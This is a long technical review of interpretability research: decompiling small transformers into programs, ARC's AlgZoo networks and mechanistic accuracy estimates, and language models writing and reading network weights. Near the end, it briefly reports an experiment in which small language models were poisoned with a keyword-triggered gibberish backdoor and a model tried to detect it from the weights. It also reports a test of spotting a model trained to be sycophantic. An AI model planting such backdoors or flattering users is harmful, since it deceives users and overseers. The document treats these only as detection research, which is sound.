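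The five formal languages on which the method failed despite generalisation are evidence against this reply. The method decompiled the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not the one for three. A short program for three exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the formula above gives one. The network may have learned something else, but it was 100% accurate at every length tested, and we can't tell from the failure whether it did or whether the method missed the short program.

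Program length can't explain that failure. The network had one layer and one head, so its exact translation, apart from the layer normalisation, has only about a dozen lines before pruning. The same is true of two of the other four failures. If D-RASP included an operation for dividing by the standard deviation, all three networks would have short exact programs, though these might still be hard to understand.

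One of those two networks recognises strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP can't express this language, so the failure agrees with the theory, but the network's perfect score on long strings doesn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings were too easy. If so, the network may not generalise after all.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence for their reading from a second round of pruning, which kept the original layer normalisation. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, so normalisation wasn't the only obstacle. This supports the view that these networks' computations are more tangled, although a different search might have found a sparser version.

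The comparison is also biased against networks that don't generalise. A network that generalises is mostly correct up to 150 tokens, so any correct program for the task will match it well. If a network doesn't generalise, the program has to reproduce its errors on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested how much this mattered on six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the networks. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero. So a network can have a fairly simple program for the lengths it has learned and still count as a failure in the main results.

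The method failed on the copying network after 1,400 training steps, when the network was 99.9% accurate on strings of up to 50 tokens and 81% accurate on the longest strings. By the end of training, the network was 99.1% accurate on the longest strings, and the method recovered the induction-head program. The program may have formed after step 1,400, or the network may already have been using it while layer normalisation's varying divisor still affected the answers. Huang and colleagues conclude only that layer normalisation played an important role until the network was perfect at the training lengths.

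Poor generalisation also doesn't prove that the task has no short program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantees for C-RASP assume an idealised form of learning, in which networks trained on increasingly long inputs converge on one algorithm. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable formula gives the required length of the training inputs in general. A narrower class of programs has an exponential bound, but even that could require training inputs far longer than 50 tokens. A network could therefore fail on longer inputs because its training inputs were too short.

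Networks with known programs, such as those that Lindner and colleagues compile with Tracr, could help show whether a failed extraction means that the method missed a program or that the network has none to find. If the method failed on a network that provably follows a short program, the method would be at fault. Huang and colleagues report no such test in the paper or its appendices. They mention Tracr and the learned decompilers only to point out that their own method works on networks trained in the standard way.

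The InterpBench networks, or those that Sun and Toneva trained to follow compiled programs, may be suitable for such a test. But Tracr's own networks have no layer normalisation, so a test on them would skip the step where the method fails. A better test would be to train networks with layer normalisation to follow the bracket program at several depths, including three, and measure how often the method recovers that program.

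### Position encodings and larger models

The method works only on transformers that, like GPT-2, learn a separate list of numbers for each position. Many newer models build position into the attention scores instead, so the translation would need a different form of `select`. Huang and colleagues argue that the theory of length generalisation is best developed for GPT-2's scheme, and that much interpretability research uses GPT-2. They add that many of their extracted programs don't use `pos` at all. These are reasonable grounds for using GPT-2's scheme to study what transformers can learn, but the method still doesn't apply to those newer models.

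Scale is a bigger obstacle. The largest networks in the study had four layers. Counted the same way, the exact translation of GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, would have more than 10³² lines. Huang and colleagues point out that pruning never writes out the full program, so this number alone doesn't rule out decompiling larger models.

Huang and colleagues' main reply is that a language model as a whole probably has no short RASP program, because predicting its training text requires grammar, facts about the world and many different skills. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The best evidence is induction heads, which language models use and which work like the extracted copying program. So far, Huang and colleagues have extracted programs only from small models trained on one task at a time, and they leave searching language models for such programs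 to future work.

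## AlgZoo: tiny trained networks that are still not understood

When Huang and colleagues failed to decompile a network, they couldn't tell whether it had no short program or their method had missed one. This can be hard to settle even in very small networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Anyone can read the weights, but nobody designed the procedure they carry out. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and did not succeed.

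The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered the networks as test cases in the debate over whether to try to explain neural networks completely. Its researchers think the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand these networks.

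### Explanations as estimates

ARC defines an explanation of a network that has learned a task as an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual way to estimate accuracy is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers.

A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. If a network chooses between ten positions, a researcher could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

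One grade is mean squared error for a given amount of computation. For sampling, this is easy to work out. If the true accuracy is p and the researcher runs N random inputs, the mean squared error is

p(1 − p) / N

Estimating an accuracy of 95.3% from 10,000 sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many inputs. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle. A method has to do well on average over many networks, because one that always returned 95% would have a small error on a network that happened to be 95.3% accurate. An easy way to get many networks is to add enough noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy substantially.

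The other grade is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise, so finding that a weight is positive when it was equally likely to be negative adds one bit. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. If the total is larger, training can't account for all the coincidences, and the explanation presumably leaves out some structure.

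Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but gives a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so a researcher who finds that two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs may not assume that they are correlated in general. By this rule, neither the behavioural matches in earlier sections nor interventions on a sample of inputs are mechanistic evidence.

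### The 10-parameter network

AlgZoo has four families of networks, one for each task. ARC has spent by far the longest on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number. A network with d hidden values reads n numbers, x(0) to x(n−1), and computes

h(0) = 0

h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh·h(t) + W_hi·x(t))

logits = W_oh·h(n)

The network outputs one logit for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. The three matrices contain d² + d + nd parameters in total. The test inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

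The smallest network that ARC describes has two hidden values and reads two numbers, so it only has to point to the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. The analysis starts by rescaling the hidden values, which leaves the outputs unchanged but turns the input weights into +1 and −1. The hidden-to-hidden weights then have the form

W_hh = [−p, q; r, −s]

where p and s lie between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. If the first number, x0, is positive, then the hidden values are

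h(1) = (x0, 0)

h(2) = (ReLU(x1 − p·x0), ReLU(r·x0 − x1))

The first entry of h(2) favours position 0 and the second favours position 1. When x1 is well above x0, only the first entry is positive, and the network correctly picks position 0 as the smaller number. When x1 is well below x0, only the second is positive, and the network correctly picks position 1. In between, both entries are positive, and the difference between the two logits is

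Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1

where a0 and a1 are positive numbers that depend on the weights. The network picks position 1 if Δ is positive. It would always be right if a0 and a1 were equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The case where x0 is negative works in the same way.

The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. On a plot of x0 against x1, these mistakes lie in two very thin wedges along the diagonal. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the plot, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle, which is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate and took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

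The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each weight in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a0 and a1 is larger in each of the four regions away from the diagonal | 4 |
| The near-equality of a0 and a1 in the two regions along the diagonal | 22 |

ARC considers 40 bits a plausible estimate, though not a measurement, of the optimisation that training used, because training probably had to push a0 and a1 together. The count also depends on how neatly someone writes the explanation. The four bits in the middle row seem unnecessary, because only one hidden value is positive in those regions, and the sizes already checked in W_hh determine which coefficient is larger.

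The analysis also leads to a readable program. Setting every weight to +1 or −1, keeping the signs that training found, makes h(2) equal to (ReLU(x1 − x0), ReLU(x0 − x1)) for every input. This hand-built network compares the two numbers directly and is always right.

### The 32-parameter network

The next network has four hidden values, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. The analysis above treated each region of the plot separately, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a much deeper network, a list of regions would contain far more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, and checking every region would take longer than sampling.

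With three numbers, this problem is already serious enough that ARC didn't accept a region-by-region explanation. Its researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries in the weights, which let one calculation stand for several. They used different sets of symmetries to produce two estimates of the network's accuracy, one requiring more computation than the other. The method performs about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less certain than they are about the smaller one.

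### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden values, or neurons, and reads ten numbers. It is 95.3% accurate. Here ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job. After rescaling, they found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that take almost no input from the other eleven. If the weights that are close to 1, −1 or 0 are rounded, then the five neurons update as follows when the network reads a new number x:

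```
new_n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)
new_n4 = ReLU(x - n2 - n4)
new_n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 - x)
new_n6 = ReLU(n2 - x)
new_n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 - x)
```

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number read so far, or 0 if all were negative. Suppose this sum is m. After the network reads the next number x, neuron 2 is m, and neuron 4 is the amount by which x exceeds m, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of m and x. Since the sum starts at 0, it is right at every step.

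The other three neurons compare the new number with earlier ones. On the input 2 5 1 3, the values are:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the latest number to neuron 7 gives the largest number so far. In the last row, this is 2 + 3 = 5. Adding the latest number to neuron 6 gives the largest number so far, excluding the one just before the latest. In the row for 1, this excludes the 5 and gives 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the latest number to neuron 1 gives the largest number so far, excluding the one two places before the latest. In the last row, this also excludes the 5 and gives 0 + 3 = 3.

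These leave-one-out maximums help with the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, and leaving out any other number doesn't change it. In the last row, leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 3, so 5 is the largest number and 3 is the second-largest.

ARC could not take this much further. Most of the other eleven neurons have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups. Rounding weights close to 1 to exactly 1 also introduces errors, which grow as the analysis moves on to neurons that depend on other neurons. ARC has not worked out how large these errors become by the end of the list, which it would need to know to estimate the accuracy. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine features like these with the symmetry-based calculations for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do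 most of the analysis.

A program can be short and still hard to understand. The exact program for the 432-parameter network consists of 16 update formulas with at most 17 terms each, plus ten sums for the logits. It would fit on a page, but it is still hard to say what most of it does.

### Networks built by hand

ARC's researchers used their partial understanding to build better networks by hand. For the three-number task, they built one with 99.99% accuracy. For the ten-number task, they extended the pattern of neurons 1, 6 and 7 until the network computed all ten leave-one-out maximums. This network has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

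Building a working network is a good test of whether an idea could solve the task, because a network built from an account with a missing step would probably fail. But it doesn't test whether the trained network uses the idea, and there is good reason to doubt that it fully does. The hand-built network has six more neurons than the trained one, so the neurons can't correspond one to one, and ARC found no counterpart in the hand-built network for most of the trained network's neurons. The two networks must also give different answers on at least about 3.7% of inputs, since the trained one is wrong on 4.7% and the hand-built one on about 1%.

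The hand-built version of the 10-parameter network is much better evidence. It has the same neurons as the trained network and the same sign on every weight, and the analysis accounts for the errors caused by the remaining differences. A hand-built network therefore supports an explanation of a trained network only as far as someone can match the two networks' parts and explain the trained network's mistakes.

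### Attempts by readers

ARC ended with a challenge to match sampling at estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. Two readers posted detailed analyses.

One reader of *AlgZoo* studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the hidden state is close to

a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0)

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest appeared. The coefficients a and b depend on δ and differ between neurons. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, though nearer 95% on some subsets. It agrees with ARC's derivation for neuron 6, which receives the largest number with the latest one left out. That is S if the latest number was the largest, and M otherwise. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps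 track of the second-largest number's position.

The other reader, Keane, studied how the network reports a position and found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest, and helps the network avoid answering with the position of the largest. Disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, so the eleven neurons that ARC couldn't explain do contribute to it.

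Keane also found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input number except the two largest is replaced with zero. This made the spiral much easier to see, but it also removed the network's mistakes, which ARC wants explained. Those mistakes must come from the eight smaller numbers. An account based on the simplified inputs would predict an accuracy of 100%, when the true figure on ordinary inputs is 95.3%.

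In reply, someone asked whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step after a large number arrives. Once these are known, the rest of the network is linear, so the remaining steps can be multiplied into a single matrix for each pair of positions. This is closer to a deduction, but it still covers only inputs with two nonzero numbers, and Keane wasn't sure it was what ARC had asked for. Neither reader estimated the network's accuracy.

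### Estimates for random networks

ARC has since made most of its progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and estimated their average output over random inputs without running any inputs through them.

Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time, describing it by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without sampling that its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method does such calculations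 for all the neurons in a layer and uses the results as inputs to the calculations for the next. Tracking higher orders gives better estimates but takes more computation.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version needs n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, up to a constant factor, where n is the width of the network. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small target error, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

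The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. If an event happens less than once in N inputs, N samples will usually miss it. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%.

The AlgZoo networks are a poor fit for this method because they are narrow and trained. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width, and K is the highest order tracked. For four layers of width 256 and K = 3, this factor is (1/64)³, or about 1 in 260,000. The 432-parameter network applies its 16 neurons ten times, so the comparable ratio is 10/16 and the factor at K = 3 is about 1/4. This comparison is rough because the conjecture is only about random MLPs, but it suggests that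 tracking higher orders would help very little.

Training creates a different problem for the method, which assumes that activations are close to normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from this. In a trained network, a few particular higher-order departures may matter most, and the method has no way to identify them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The much harder inductive step would update the estimate's advice after each training step to point to the structure just added. ARC has not yet shown how to do this.

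Later work has mostly extended the base case. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) gives estimators for several random mathematical problems, none of which has learned parameters. ARC also started a public contest to improve on its estimates for random MLPs (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the contest moved in June from networks with 8 hidden layers to ones with 32, and the prizes exceed $150,000.

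In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the matching sampling principle. The squared error of sampling with N samples falls in proportion to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, so that the corresponding sum is finite. They found such methods for several problems, but in December, after about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. They verified the counterexample with the proof checker Lean.

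The counterexample doesn't affect the original principle, which only requires a tie with sampling. But if the stronger conjecture had been true, and every problem had a mechanistic method that strictly beat sampling, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for any method that did so, without having to define "mechanistic". Hilton and colleagues point out that this would have been an imperfect substitute for a definition, because some refined forms of sampling also beat plain sampling. A contest entry could also do well by refining sampling, so in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC reserves some prizes for the method that most improves its understanding. It is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by language models.

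### A number or a program

A reader who wants a program could object that ARC is asking for something else. A mechanistic estimate is a number, and the calculation behind it doesn't have to be understandable to a person. At width 256, the full set of third-order cumulants for one layer has more than 16 million entries. Nobody could learn from a perfect estimate of 95.3% how the network handles the list 2 5 1 3, while the five update formulas above give at least some of its steps. ARC largely accepts this description, calling its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

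The standard can also reject a good program. Suppose someone found a short program that reproduced the 432-parameter network's computation step by step, including all its mistakes. The program's accuracy might still be hard to calculate without running it on many inputs, and then it would fail ARC's test. So the lack of a good accuracy estimate doesn't show that the network has no readable program.

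Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. ARC wants to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, and then train the model to lower that estimate. As *Competing with sampling* explains, sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. A reliable estimate is enough for this purpose, but not for learning which algorithm the network found or replacing the network with code.

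ARC's best argument is that prediction reveals gaps that a readable explanation can hide. The explanation of the 432-parameter network based on leave-one-out maximums is convincing, and those maximums even led to a better network. But it left out the approximation errors and most of the neurons, which became obvious only when an estimate was required. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, compares this with physics and mathematics, where people consider a phenomenon understood once an analysis of its mechanism agrees with experiment. Nobody can yet explain a language model's success rate on a set of maths problems in this way. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%, and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

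## Language models that write network weights and read them back

In November 2026, two general-purpose language models each translated the same network, which had 20,486 parameters, into a Python program that matched it in every case tested. A language model had written that network's weights, without any training. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center could not explain a trained network with 432 parameters.

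In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes a network's weights by reasoning about what they compute, without a training loop. The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026).

### A Breakout network in one reply

Takehi and colleagues at MIT asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write the weights of a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. They gave Astra the game's rules and source code. The network has 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and six outputs, one for each action. The inputs record where each of six kinds of object is on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra had to write the weights in a single reply and could not run code, train the network or test it.

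The network scored 517 on average. Takehi and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture for 500 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards, and the best scored 25. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra scored lower than PPO on the other two games, with 53 to 55 on Asterix and 53 to 89 on Seaquest.

The day after the post appeared, four researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues report that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. They warn that the PPO networks were probably poorly tuned, since other researchers have reached about 679 on Breakout with PPO, though possibly under different conditions. The scores therefore show that Astra can write a working network,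 but not that writing a network's weights works better than training them.

To test whether Astra had memorised a Breakout network from its training data, Goworek and colleagues asked it to write networks for two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions. The networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515 on both, so Astra was evidently working from the source code.

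They also asked several models for the same strategy as a Python program:

| Model | Released | Breakout, program | Breakout, network | Asterix, program | Asterix, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
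| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Opus 5.5's average of 112 on Breakout includes two runs in which it reached its output limit before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. In every row, the program did better than the network. The July models could already write a strong program for one game or the other, but no strong networks. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new ability is translating a program into weights.

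### What the written network computes

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first hidden layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column in which it will reach the paddle's row, allowing for bounces off the side walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. In outline, the program is:

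```
landing = predict_column(ball, direction)
if landing < paddle:
    move left
elif landing > paddle:
    move right
else:
    stay
```

For example, if the ball is in column 2, five rows above the paddle and moving diagonally to the right, it will land in column 7. The bricks don't affect the network's choices.

The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes its neurons work as on/off switches. If a neuron applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and has a weight of 500, an input of just 0.01 gives tanh(5), or 0.9999, so almost any input switches the neuron fully on or off. With a weight of 0.08, the median size in a PPO network for the game, an input of 1 gives only about 0.08, and the output varies smoothly with the input. Nearly all the weights in the PPO network are nonzero, and none is larger than 9.

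### Translating it back into Python

Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to decompile the network independently. Each received the weights, the architecture, the game's rules and source code, and a description of the inputs and outputs. They could use Python to analyse the weights. The instructions forbade them to run the network or any of its layers, simulate the game, use the web or look at files outside their own folders. Nothing enforced these rules, but another agent later checked for breaches and found none.

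Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs and the network each had an average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

The models also decompiled Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and again matched them in every state tested. If the models had simply written a good Breakout program from the rules, it would not have reproduced the choices of the network that scored 1. Both models also succeeded on Astra's network when they knew nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

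There is also some evidence that the programs follow the network's own steps. Both models described the same two direction neurons and four landing neurons, and their accounts matched the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. Goworek and colleagues don't report checking these steps with interventions.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) did use interventions, on other written networks. Language models wrote these networks for 20 unpublished puzzle games. In five of the best networks, Lehmann used the language models' descriptions of particular components to predict what disabling them would do, and 14 of 17 predictions were correct. In one network, disabling the component described as a flood fill, which spreads a signal across connected cells, reduced success from 97% to zero.

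### Reading networks that came from training

In the original post, Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of four networks trained with PPO to play different games. Each network had about 17,000 weights, and Astra named all four games. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 out of 12 attempts. Shuffling the weights within each matrix reduced both models' accuracy to chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

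But naming the game does not require understanding the network. The inputs had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", and each corresponded to a known cell of the grid. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input, then plotted the results as heatmaps. The agent heatmap for Breakout shows a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the Pac-Man heatmaps show the corridors of the maze. These patterns appear because the weights leaving an input that is never active get no updates during training and keep their small initial values.

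Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three other games, two of which they had designed themselves. They showed each network to Astra three times, without tools:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole. The agent walks to one of nine holes and hits the mole with the "do nothing" action. | The nine holes, the fact that some hold a danger, and the game's name in all three runs | How to hit a mole. Astra thought that stepping on one was enough. |
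| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. | The moving target on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and the fact that "up" has no effect | The ship as the source of the hazards. Astra called the game Frogger every time. |
| A shooter stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets. | The single row, and in one run the two firing actions | The shooting, in the other two runs, and the fact that missed shots wrap around the screen |

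Astra clearly read the layout from the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained much less, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But a person could see most of this layout in the heatmaps, which show nothing about what each action does.

Some of the missing facts may not be in the weights. To dodge a bullet, the asteroid network needs the bullet's position but not the identity of whoever fired it. But the mole network has to output the action that hits a mole at the right moment, so a correct program for that network would have to include that action.

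In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks to play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory rather than from a grid, so the inputs had no spatial layout. Opus 5.5 still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, perhaps helped by published lists of what each byte stores. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when asked what text three small language models had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, though one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reading weights without tools. The model Ahmed tested seemed to combine calculations on small groups of weights with guesses about what was likely, and did not trace the computation through the network.

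Language models have done better at finding one mechanism. Kundu asked which attention heads in the same small language models copy earlier text, and in all 15 runs Opus 5.5's answer included the head that measurements had identified. In the original study, Astra's lists for three similar models were exactly right. Both Opus 5.5 and Astra could use Python, and Astra used a known method of multiplying weight matrices. Identifying the heads that copy text is a finding about how a trained network works, but it is far from extracting a program for the whole model.

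Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could detect a backdoor by reading weights as text. They trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. When the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model out of a pair in all ten runs. It had noticed that some rare tokens looked trained in one model and untrained in the other, probably because the gibberish contained them. When the poisoned examples came at the end of training, it picked correctly in only seven of ten runs. It never found the keyword, so someone checking a model for hidden behaviour would have learned that something was odd about it, but not what it would do.

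### How far the comparison goes

The decompilation matched the written network perfectly, while the descriptions of the trained networks were only partial. Training probably makes networks much harder to read, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The models decompiling the written network had Python and usually the game's source code, and they had to reproduce the network's choices. Astra had neither tools nor the game's rules when it read the trained networks, and it had to say what the game was. The fairest comparison would be to decompile a PPO network under the conditions used for the written one, but Goworek and colleagues report no such attempt.

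The decompilation results show that these written networks are very easy to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own Breakout networks scored about 31, also decompiled Astra's network perfectly. A test that a weaker model can pass completely can't show which of two good methods is better. Like success on Tracr's networks, passing it is little evidence of how well a method will work on trained networks.

Even among the written networks, small design choices affected how exact the translation could be. The decision neurons in Astra's network always switch fully on or off, so the extracted programs match it even on boards that could never occur in the game. The decision neurons in Opus 5.5's network use weights of ±3 and can stop halfway between on and off on impossible boards, so its extracted programs are exact only for boards that can occur.

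### Criticisms of the original post

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post presents several different techniques as one ability. Astra worked from printed weights alone, without tools, in only three of the post's eight experiments. Those three involved game networks and small image generators. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs, and in some it could also run the model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks the two kinds of experiment should be treated separately.

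Most of the reading results rest on very few attempts. Willison got a much smaller open model to identify a game network, but when Goworek and colleagues ran that model 132 times, it was right in a little under 40% of runs, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. A single success would have made it look more reliable than it was. In another of the original experiments, Astra had to say which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning trained to flatter the user. It failed all four times when given only the weights, then succeeded on three pairs when it could also see attention patterns. Maier notes that guessing would give three correct answers one time in eight.

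Maier's main complaint about the written networks is that Takehi and colleagues did not compare them with the same strategies in ordinary code. The table above gives that comparison for Breakout and Asterix, and the code did better in both. Lehmann also found that code did better on the 20 unpublished games. With feedback on their attempts, the four strongest models wrote Python programs that solved 97–100% of the test episodes, while their weights for a fixed architecture solved 33–56%. When the models could also design the architecture, their networks solved 68–90%.

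The post's best-known result was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Critics accept the improvement but not the description of how it came about:

- Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction.
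- Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reproduced the effect with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights.
- Kundu had Opus 5.5 attempt the same repair. It reached 51–58% by adjusting the model's output layer. About a third of the gain came from a change that simply made the model's choice of words more random.

Astra and Opus 5.5 fixed the same fault in different places, and neither needed a program for the model. Other language-model repairs have proved harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks of reading, fixing and writing weights. The best agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

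### Transformers written to be explained

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for weights that people could understand. The agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, writes code that sets every weight in a small transformer. It then sees the network's score on 200 examples and revises the code, for 30 to 50 rounds. The agent may not use training of any kind and is instructed to prefer simple structures.

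The researchers ran Opus 5.5 twice on each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates in a standard format. All 26 runs ended with a network that got all 2,000 new test examples right. Opus usually found an accurate network early and spent most of its rounds shrinking it. Its smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which are weaker models.

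Most of the networks carry out textbook algorithms. One way to find the greatest common divisor of A and B is to keep replacing the pair with

(|A − B|, min(A, B))

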